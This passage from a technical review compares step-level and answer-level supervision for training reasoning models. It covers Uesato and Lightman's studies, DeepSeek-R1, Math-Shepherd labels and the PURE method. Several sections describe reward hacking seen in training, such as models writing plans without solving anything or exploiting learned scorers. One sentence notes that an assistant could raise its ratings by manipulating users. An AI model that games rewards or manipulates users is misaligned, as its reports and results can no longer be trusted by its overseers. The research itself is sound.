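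GoV, the method PRO was compared with, only checks whether steps follow from earlier ones. Across four language models used as the checker, PRO was 0 to 6 percentage points better at finding the first error in school arithmetic solutions. In a number puzzle of adjustable length, GoV was slightly better on the shortest version, but PRO found 56.5% of the errors on the longest, compared with 46.6% for GoV. This fits the idea that looking back matters more when an error has had more steps to spread.

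On medical reasoning, PRO found 27–42% of the errors and GoV found 12–34%, but PRO also raised more false alarms. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the checker, PRO passed only 48.9% of the correct traces, compared with 59.1% for GoV. Someone who relied on PRO in that setup would spend much of their time inspecting sound reasoning, and might change some of it unnecessarily.

### Editing an explanation of the model's internal state

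Vitenko changed the model's internal state, rather than its written trace, using a pair of models called a natural language autoencoder. One turns the numbers that make up the state into a written explanation, and the other turns an explanation back into numbers. To edit the state, a program changes the explanation, converts the old and new versions into numbers, and adds the difference to the original state.

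Vitenko trained such a pair for Qwen3-1.7B. The last paragraph of each explanation predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a prediction that the model would continue the solution, or with one that it would double-check. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's next paragraph opened with doubt after a single, fairly weak edit.

| Edit | Where the model had originally continued | Where the model had originally written "Wait" |
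|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 96.5 |
| "Double-check" | 35.1 | 96.7 |
| "Continue" | 6.5 | 74.2 |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5 | 94.1 |

Each edit pushed the model in the intended direction, although most of the doubt remained after the "continue" edit. The explanations describe the state much more loosely than the scores in a concept bottleneck model do. On reasoning text, the numbers rebuilt from the explanations captured only about 30% of the variation in the real states. One explanation quoted a sentence that was not in the trace.

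Vitenko then averaged the "continue" edits from 35 points in a single trace into one fixed change and applied it at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning on other problems. On a standard set of school arithmetic problems, the model wrote 45.8% less and its accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. When asked to be concise instead, it wrote 34.9% less with almost no loss of accuracy. On competition problems, the fixed change shortened the model's writing by only 14.1% and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

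The loss is probably larger because the change suppresses useful checks along with unnecessary ones. In a sample of 1,000 traces, only 1.8% of the episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one. Vitenko tried to spare these by building the change only from episodes in which the answer was already right, but the result was almost identical to the original. Another attempt skipped the change whenever a small classifier predicted a useful check, but this preserved no more accuracy than skipping it at random. Vitenko didn't test whether the explanations were necessary, so two handwritten sentences, one about checking and one about continuing, might have produced much the same change.

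## Two comparisons of step labels and answer labels in mathematics

People can train a model by labeling its reasoning steps or only its final answers. Two experiments in mathematics shaped the debate over which is better. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that training on answers alone led to almost the same accuracy as training on steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that step labels were clearly better. The two groups mostly measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

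### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems with human-written solutions. They trained on 7,118 problems and tested on 1,319. All their systems started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

They measured answer error, the percentage of test problems with a wrong final answer, and reasoning error, the percentage of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Reasoning error excludes problems with wrong answers because those can already be found by checking an answer key.

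The system that relied most on final answers had only five worked solutions, as examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and a program kept those with the right final answer. Fine-tuning then made the model more likely to write similar solutions. This cycle, which the researchers ran five times, is a simple form of reinforcement learning called expert iteration.

The system that relied most on steps was trained by supervised fine-tuning on the full human solutions. It learned to imitate good steps, but nobody labeled the steps it wrote itself.

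At test time, each system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one. The simplest method is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. A reward model can improve on this by giving more weight to solutions it scores highly. The researchers first trained an outcome reward model. Because they had only 9,856 step labels, covering 1,560 solutions, they started from the trained outcome reward model and trained it further on those labels to produce a process reward model.

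At first, the annotators also had to write a correction for each faulty step, but the researchers found it hard to explain precisely what they wanted. Some corrections followed the reference solution too closely when the model had used a different, valid method.

The reward models also guided reinforcement learning. With the outcome reward model, the system learned to imitate the highest-scoring of 96 full solutions. With the process reward model, it wrote 96 versions of the next step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. The table shows the main results in percent.

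| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
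| Reinforcement learning on outcome reward model scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on outcome reward model scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on process reward model scores | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show nearly the same answer error, although the first system needed only a number for each problem and the second needed a full written solution. But about one in five of the first system's right answers came with faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model reached the right answer, 12, using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

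Uesato and colleagues also report lowering the best published answer error from 16.8% to 12.7% and the best published reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%. These improvements don't measure the effect of replacing answer labels with step labels. The earlier figures come from two different models. Both new figures come from the system in the second-last row, which learned from human solutions and from a reward model trained on answer labels. It used none of the annotators' step labels.

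The reasoning error rates are rough estimates based on 200 correct answers per system. For the system in the first row, the rate would be 7.9% if two annotators had to agree on an error and 31.7% if one was enough. For the second row, the corresponding figures would be 4.8% and 18.0%. The differences between 3.4%, 3.5% and 3.8% are therefore too small to be meaningful.

### Learning to check steps from answer labels

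Using an outcome reward model reduced reasoning errors, even though the model was trained without labels for individual steps. The system's reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when it learned from the reward model's scores instead of from final answers.

Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer labels it had trained on. They suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for such a model than working out the answer.

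Some of this difference is unavoidable. Suppose a solution to the pen problem has the lines 96, 81 and $172, with an error in the last. The answer label marks every line as incorrect, but a model that has read only the first line can't predict the error, so it will give that line a high score, which agrees with the step label. However, the researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at last lines. On a last line, the two labels differ only when a right answer follows from wrong reasoning.

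*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses this effect deliberately. A reward model judges each step and then the whole solution. Training rewards the model only for its judgement of the whole solution, but its judgements of the steps serve as step labels.

Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may depend on the subject, because a wrong step in mathematics rarely leads to the right answer. The tests in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) support this. On 500 competition problems, a mismatch between reasoning and answer was extremely rare. But a model judging which of two responses is better can easily be right by luck, and in that task correct verdicts often came with flawed justifications. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a small specialised model.

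Sounder reasoning also made it easier to tell when a system was likely to be wrong. When Uesato and colleagues let the fine-tuned system skip the 30% of problems where its chosen solution scored lowest, its answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fifth of the original rate. The error of the system trained on final answers fell only to about a third of its original rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when the steps reliably indicate the answer.

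### Competition problems and 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues used models fine-tuned from GPT-4 and a harder set of competition problems, MATH. They had one fixed model write all the solutions and used the reward models only to choose among them, not to train the solver. A problem counted as solved if the chosen solution had the right final answer.

People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were valid but made no progress. They could see the final answer but not a worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. In an early phase, they could write a step themselves if all the model's suggestions were wrong. This often led to long series of reasonable steps that got nowhere, or to solutions that needed constant correction. The researchers therefore switched to finished solutions, which people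 labelled step by step until the first mistake. The researchers published the labels as a dataset called PRM800K.

The process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct. To compare whole solutions, the researchers multiplied these probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The result estimates the probability that every step is correct. The outcome reward model gives a single probability at the end of the solution.

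The two models can rank solutions differently. The table shows invented scores for two solutions to the pen problem. Solution A contains the two cancelling errors, and solution B is correct but less direct.

| Solution | Outcome reward model | Process reward model, each step | Process reward model, whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 × 8 = 86; 86 − 15 = 81; 81 × $2 = $162 | 0.90 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.95 | 0.02 |
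| B: 12 × 8 = 96; 96 × $2 = $192; 15 × $2 = $30; $192 − $30 = $162 | 0.85 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.81 |

The outcome reward model chooses A. In its training, solutions like A and B were both labeled "right", so a more familiar layout could be enough to give A the higher score. The process reward model chooses B because the low score for A's first step lowers the product of A's step scores. Lightman's test would count both choices as correct, since both solutions end in $162. Uesato's second measure would count A as a reasoning error. When the competing solutions have different answers, the choice also affects accuracy.

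Multiplying the scores slightly penalises long solutions. A three-step solution with 0.95 for each step would score 0.86 overall, which is higher than B's score. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, but it made little difference in practice.

When the process reward model chose the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, it solved 78.2% of the 500 test problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting. The gap between the two reward models widened as the number of solutions grew, perhaps because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look right. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority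 voting.

### Choosing which solutions to label

A reward model learns little from labels on obvious mistakes. Lightman and colleagues therefore had people label mainly solutions with wrong final answers that their current best reward model scored highly. Each contained at least one mistake that the model had missed. This is a form of active learning, in which the model's current weaknesses determine which examples people label next. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

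In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as labelling solutions at random. They also tried updating the model that selected the solutions as new labels came in, but this was unstable and did not improve results. The selection relied on an answer key to identify wrong answers, so even the step labels depended partly on checking answers.

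### A large reward model in place of human labellers

The main comparison was not a controlled one. The outcome reward model had trained on 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the process reward model, whose training solutions the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. A fair test would have required far more human labels. Lightman and colleagues instead used their large process reward model to label solutions for much smaller reward models. They gave the same solutions three kinds of labels:

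- step labels from the large model, up to the first mistake
- one label per solution from the large model, which was "right" only if the model accepted every step
- one label per solution from checking the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The second kind of label did noticeably better than the third, which the researchers attribute to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

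The experiment therefore separates two advantages of step labels. Comparing the first two kinds of label shows the value of knowing where the mistake is, and comparing the last two shows the value of rejecting lucky answers. The researchers consider the second kind the fairer baseline because they think lucky answers are a bigger problem in MATH than elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, expected right answers to be a better sign of sound reasoning in mathematics than in other fields.

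The large model was an imperfect substitute for people. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up the same. The large model accepted a solution that included only five ways for this to happen, when there are ten because Bob can return either of two balls of the same colour. The researchers measured all the small reward models by the final answers they chose, so the large model's errors could affect the training but not the scoring.

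### Why the two results differ

Lightman and colleagues mainly attribute the difference to the amount of data. They had people label about 75,000 solutions, compared with 1,560 in the earlier study. In their small-scale experiment, a few step labels gave about the same accuracy as many answer labels, and step labels gave higher accuracy than answer labels as their number grew. They also used harder problems and a stronger model than the earlier study.

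The two main findings also concern different questions. Uesato and colleagues' finding comes from training the solver, either by rewarding right answers or by having it imitate human solutions. Lightman's group never trained the solver on either kind of feedback. The closest match in the earlier study is its comparison of two reward models for the same fine-tuned solver. Answer error was 14.1% with the process reward model and 14.8% with the outcome reward model, a small difference in the same direction as the later result. The clearest benefit of step-based training in the earlier study was fewer reasoning errors, which the later study did not measure.

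Lightman and colleagues also say the earlier study by Uesato's group showed that step supervision reached similar accuracy with less data, but Uesato's group had reported that answer supervision needed fewer labels.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) ran a small experiment that used step rewards to train the solver directly. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and rewarded it for the share of its calculations that matched the reference solution. The model got 63.73% of answers right, compared with 53.75% when they rewarded only the final answer.

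This is a much larger gain in accuracy than in the 2022 study, but the reasoning did not improve. On 45 questions, 22% of the solutions were logically sound after training on step rewards alone, compared with 40% after training on answer rewards. This contradicts the abstract, which reports that step rewards made the reasoning more valid. The step-trained model also wrote longer solutions, which sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves. A mix of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward raised the share of sound solutions to 60%, with 61.10% right answers. The soundness percentages are uncertain because they come from only 45 questions, but they show that rewarding correct calculations does not necessarily reward coherent arguments.

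### Does step supervision make models safer?

OpenAI announced the Lightman study in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which presents the result as good news for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI argues that step supervision directly rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse, while answer supervision may reward reasoning they would reject. Safer methods sometimes make a model less capable, and this loss is called an alignment tax. OpenAI says that step supervision, which it considers safer, had a negative alignment tax because it also gave better results.

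The experiment supports the claim about better results more than the claim about safety, because the researchers trained only the models that chose among solutions. The solver never learned from step rewards, so the study doesn't show whether such rewards would make its reasoning more honest or easier to follow. Human approval is also an imperfect standard, since people can overlook the same subtle mistakes that the reward model missed in the problem with the two bags.

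The 2022 study offers more direct evidence because it measured reasoning errors. Even on that measure, the outcome reward model achieved most of the improvement without any step labels. But Uesato and colleagues think that mathematics may understate the difference between the two kinds of feedback, because a wrong step in mathematics usually prevents a right answer. In other settings bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

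OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how far the results would carry over to other subjects. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) still called it an open question whether models trained on PRM800K could find errors in fields such as medicine and law. They published expert-marked solutions in medicine, science, programming and other fields so that researchers could test this.

### Step labels outside mathematics

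Reward models trained on mathematics help little in subjects far from it. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reward model trained on PRM800K to weight the votes among 16 solutions. Compared with ordinary majority voting, this raised accuracy by 4.80 percentage points in mathematics and 2.00 in chemistry, but only 0.34 in philosophy and 0.20 in history.

Training on subjects other than mathematics helped. Zeng and colleagues had a language model label the steps of solutions in 14 subjects. The resulting reward model improved on majority voting by 7.9% in law, while the one trained on mathematics improved on it by 1.3%. From a manual check, they estimate that about 75% of their solutions had correct labels, compared with about 80% for PRM800K, which people labelled, so human labels are imperfect too. The labelling model needed to see the right answer. Without it, and with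 simpler instructions, the model accepted only 7% of a sample of solutions, most of which people or the original labelling had judged correct.

This shows that step labels from the right subject work better than step labels from the wrong one, but not that they work better than answer labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared step labels with answer labels in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. In mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, a process reward model that scored solutions directly beat an outcome reward model of the same design. Across the 14 subjects, the two did about equally well. Among models that wrote a critique before giving a score, the outcome version did better, and it was the best of the four overall.

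One reason is that longer solutions give a process reward model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it accepts each correct step with probability 0.98, independently of the others. It will accept every step of a correct 10-step solution 82% of the time, but every step of a correct 50-step solution only 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the error of a process reward model grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of an outcome reward model stays within a fixed limit.

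Training labels that stop at the first mistake also teach process reward models that a solution with a wrong step has failed, even though newer reasoning models often notice their mistakes and recover. Lee and colleagues tested process reward models on a set of mathematics solutions in which 15.3% contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. The models did particularly badly on these. However, the test counts any rejection of a right answer as an error, so it would penalise a model for rejecting the solution with cancelling errors in the pen problem, even though a step checker should reject it.

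Label quality also limits what the comparison can show. Outside mathematics, the step labels came from a language model, while the answer labels came from an answer key. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of PRM800K's labels, the accuracy of the direct process reward model dropped sharply. Their results are therefore a reason to avoid model-generated step labels, but they don't show that careful human labels would fail outside mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also notes that automatic step labels can be less reliable than human ones.

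Medicine now has a large set of expert-checked step labels. For *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 86 physicians reviewed solutions to medical questions, and some of the solutions contained planted errors. One solution includes a made-up blood test result and uses it in later steps, but still reaches the correct diagnosis. Most process reward models trained on mathematics missed most of the clinical errors.

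A reward model trained on the medical labels scored 86.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines finding wrong steps with accepting correct ones, compared with 75.4 for the best general-purpose model. The physicians' review increased the share of errors found by 6.55 percentage points and reduced false alarms on error-free solutions from 5.6% to 2.1%. The trained model still missed nearly half of the cases where the reasoning skipped a necessary step. Planted errors may also differ from those that models make on their own.

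Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, went further and used step feedback to train a medical solver. Clinicians helped write 15 criteria, such as whether a step assesses the evidence it cites, and a language model judged each step by the relevant ones. The training then combined two kinds of credit:

credit for step k = credit for the answer + 0.05 × credit for step k's reasoning

The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions, in percent.

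| Rewards | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Answer and one reasoning score for the whole attempt | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Answer and a separate score for each step | 47.8 | 61.2 |

Scoring each step separately helped, but giving a single score for the whole reasoning hardly did. This suggests much of the benefit came from showing the model which steps were good. The advantage over answer rewards shrank to 1.1 and 2.1 points when the models had first learned from a stronger model's solutions. The models' reasoning also scored higher on the clinicians' criteria, but this is weaker evidence because training had rewarded them for meeting those criteria.

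Step labels are harder to define for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. A search that finds nothing may still have been worth trying. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, therefore had people label 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. Once an agent made a mistake, every step that depended on the mistake also counted as harmful until the agent corrected it. Unlike labels that stop at the first error, these labels can credit an agent for recovering.

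Fan and colleagues then compared ways of choosing the best of eight attempts at a research task. For the three strongest models they tested, choosing by step scores alone did worse than choosing by a model's judgement of whether each attempt had succeeded. But filtering the attempts by that judgement first, then choosing among the remaining ones by step scores, improved accuracy for all five models, by 1.9 to 15 percentage points. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 53 questions, in which case the smallest gain would be one question.

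## DeepSeek-R1 and the return to answer-only rewards

Lightman and colleagues made a strong case for step labels, but a major advance in training models to reason did not use them. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned to solve hard mathematics and programming problems mainly from rewards for correct answers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training, and the supplement to the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), explains why the company gave up on process reward models.

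### Rewards for the answer and the format

The clearest test was R1-Zero, an experimental version that started from a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on human solutions because it suspected that imitating people would limit what the model could discover. Human solutions also tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that help with hard problems.

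DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards. For the accuracy reward, a program compared the final answer with an answer key or, for programming problems, ran the code on test cases. For the format reward, the model had to put its reasoning between two markers, apart from the answer. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

DeepSeek turned these rewards into changes to the model with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of attempts, 16 in the case of R1-Zero. The algorithm then gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

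Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the pen problem and two of them end in $162. All eight follow the format, so the format reward raises every total equally and can be ignored. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

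| Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The two that end in $162 | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 |
| The other six | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 |

As under Bista's simpler rule, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including those in any false lines. A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer of the others are correct. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

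Training then adjusts the model to maximise the following quantity, averaged over attempts and questions:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of the attempt under the updated model, π, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good attempt more probable brings no further gain once the ratio reaches the upper limit. In one stage of training R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a loose limit that let an attempt become 11 times as probable. The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference version, π_ref. DeepSeek gave this term a small weight, β = 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change substantially over the course of training.

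An older algorithm, PPO, also trains a second model to predict the final reward from a partly written attempt. DeepSeek considers this prediction especially difficult for long reasoning, because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. In a test on mathematics problems, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after tuning. The tuned setting relied more on the actual final reward and less on predictions made along the way.

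### What R1-Zero achieved

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it further to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the human competitors' average. The model also wrote longer and longer responses, although the training did not reward length, and began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often.

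Answer rewards probably didn't create these habits from nothing. The web pages used to train the starting model contained a lot of mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek suggests that this gave the model plausible solutions to try, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Model size also mattered, as DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. In early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the same kind of training brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models repeated themselves as their responses grew longer.

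R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and several more training stages. A version fine-tuned on the readable examples scored only 59.0% on AIME, but reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the right language, which slightly lowered its performance. R1 was therefore rewarded for more than its final answers, but the language reward didn't depend on whether a reasoning step was correct.

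### Why DeepSeek dropped step scores

DeepSeek gives several reasons for abandoning process reward models. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too slow to produce at scale. A learned scorer also creates a risk of reward hacking, where the model earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Retraining the scorer to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates training.

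DeepSeek still found these models useful for choosing among finished responses, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used them. But it judged their benefits too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. The supplement gives no accuracy figures for this failed attempt, and DeepSeek cautions that its experience doesn't prove the approach can't work.

Several of these objections apply to learned reward models in general, whether they score steps or final answers. DeepSeek also refused to use learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen models exploit both kinds during large-scale training. It was therefore partly choosing between a learned scorer and a fixed rule, and it had a fixed rule only for the answers. For tasks such as writing, where no rule can check the result, DeepSeek did use learned reward models. It used them only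 for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Step labels made from final answers

Two of R1's core contributors, Zhihong Shao and Peiyi Wang, had earlier helped develop the kind of automatic labels that DeepSeek doubted. The method, described in *Math-Shepherd* (2023), labels reasoning steps without human annotators. A language model continues a solution several times from the step in question, and a program counts how many of the continuations reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 do, the step's soft label is 6/8 = 0.75. Its hard label is 1, because the hard label is 0 only if every continuation fails.

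The pen solution with the cancelling errors shows how a wrong step can pass. The counts below are invented but plausible.

| Step | Continuations that reach $162 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 86 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | no |
| 86 − 15 = 81 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 81 × $2 = $162 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | yes |

After the first line, one continuation corrects the slip, which is enough for a hard label of 1. After the second line, 81 happens to be the right number of pens, so every continuation succeeds and the false subtraction gets a perfect score. Conversely, a valid step in a hard problem gets 0 if the model that continues it is too weak to finish.

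These labels are attached to steps, but all the information in them comes from final answers. They show whether a particular model can still reach the right answer from a given step, which can differ from whether the step is correct.

More continuations don't necessarily make hard labels more accurate. Suppose a continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer. The chance that at least one succeeds, giving the step a hard label of 1, is 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% with four continuations and 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57% with eight. When Shao and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, the hard labels agreed with their judgement 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more.

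The method also takes a lot of computation, since every step needs its own set of continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) uses binary search to find only the first wrong step. In a faulty 16-step solution, the program tests step 8 first. If a continuation from there reaches the right answer, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first half. This takes about 4 tests instead of 16, but a continuation that reaches the right answer by luck, despite an earlier mistake, can send the search to the wrong half.

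Despite their flaws, the labels were useful. Shao and colleagues labeled about 440,000 solutions, trained a process reward model on them, and used its scores as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter solver. The table shows the percentage of problems the solver got right.

| Training of the solver | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Then rewards from an outcome reward model | 81.8 | 31.3 |
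| Then rewards from the process reward model | 84.1 | 33.0 |

In this experiment, step scores beat answer scores in reinforcement learning, the setting where DeepSeek later gave up on step scores. But both sets of rewards came from learned models. The experiment did not test DeepSeek's method of rewarding the solver directly for matching the answer key.

### What the Qwen team found

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of step labels. The team, which works on Alibaba's Qwen models, had first tried the continuation method, with eight continuations per step. They tested each resulting reward model in two ways. In the first test, the model chose the best of eight solutions, and the researchers counted how often its choice had the right answer. In the second, it had to find the first wrong step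 in a solution or recognise that there was none. The second score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model does well on both faulty and correct solutions.

| Source of step labels | Labeled solutions | Right answers, best of 8 (%) | Finding the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model that judged each step | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

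The methods ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. The model trained on human labels used less than a third of the data and was by far the best at finding errors, but it had the lowest rate of right answers. The differences in right answers are small, and none of the three models beat simple majority voting, which got 66.2% right.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the first test is scored. As in the test by Lee and colleagues, a strict step checker loses points for rejecting right answers that rest on faulty steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also noticed that many existing process reward models had partly turned into answer checkers, since they tended to give their lowest score to the last step, where the answer is.

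The weakness of the continuation labels was clearest on olympiad-level problems. On the hardest set, the model trained on them found 12.1% of the errors and accepted only 54.4% of the correct solutions. The model trained on human labels found 29.8% and accepted 86.3%. This fits how the labels work, because the continuing model has more chances to fail after a valid step when the problem is hard.

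To fix this, the researchers kept only the solutions where the continuations and the judging model agreed on where the error was. Training on the remaining data, about 40% of the original, produced an error finder about as good as one trained on all of the judge's labels. After similar filtering of a larger dataset, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) argues for soft labels on the grounds that a fraction near 0.5 marks an uncertain step, which then has less influence on training. That makes sense when the labels are noisy, but if a step is valid and the problem is just difficult, a label of 0.5 wrongly counts it as half a mistake.

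### Gaming a sum of step scores

Even with good labels, the step scores still have to be combined into a reward. Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards over time. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8, for a total of 1.0. If the model adds four true but useless steps that score 0.9 each, the total rises to 4.6, even though the mistake is still there. If the reward were the lowest score instead, it would stay at −0.8.

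In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used this idea in a method called PURE. They point out that people who use step scores to choose among finished solutions often judge each solution by its lowest score, since one bad step can ruin it. Training on the sum of the scores therefore optimizes for something different. PURE credits the worst step and every step before it with the worst step's score, and gives the steps after it zero.

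In practice they soften the rule by giving each score rᵢ a weight that grows as the score falls:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

For each step, they then add up the weighted scores from that step onward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. As the setting T approaches zero, the weight of every step except the worst one also approaches zero, which gives the strict rule.

The table works through one of their training examples, a problem about rotating a complex number, with T = 1. The first three steps discuss what to do, and the other six carry it out. Leaving aside the baseline, a step's credit determines whether training makes that step more or less probable.

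| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by lowest score, strict | Credit by lowest score, softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
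| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

The sum for step 1 is the total of all nine scores, while the sum for step 9 is just −0.32. Under this rule, training strongly encourages the planning steps and discourages all the steps that carry out the plan. As a result, the models learned to write plans without solving anything. Under the softened rule, training makes every step of this failed solution less probable, most of all step 5, where the first mistake occurs.

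Training with summed scores collapsed almost immediately. With the lowest-score rule, step scores alone reached about the same accuracy as answer rewards in 30% as many training steps. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B supplemented step scores with a 10% share of rewards from checking answers, and averaged 53.3% on five sets of mathematics problems.

These results suggest that part of the reward hacking DeepSeek worried about comes from how training adds up the scores. But the lowest-score rule did not end reward hacking. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues also saw models squeeze a whole response into a single step or write responses with no steps at all, and had to fix each problem separately. Checking answers could also make training collapse within five updates when the checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct.

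*Beyond Correctness* (2025) used step scores only to decide which of a model's attempts to keep for training. For this purpose, the average score worked better than the lowest score or the sum, probably because one badly judged step has less effect on an average. A model also has less opportunity to game the scores when they only filter attempts that an answer key has already graded.

### Does learning from answers take more data?

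*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, rewarding only the final answer wastes less information than you might expect when a single number has to cover thousands of tokens.

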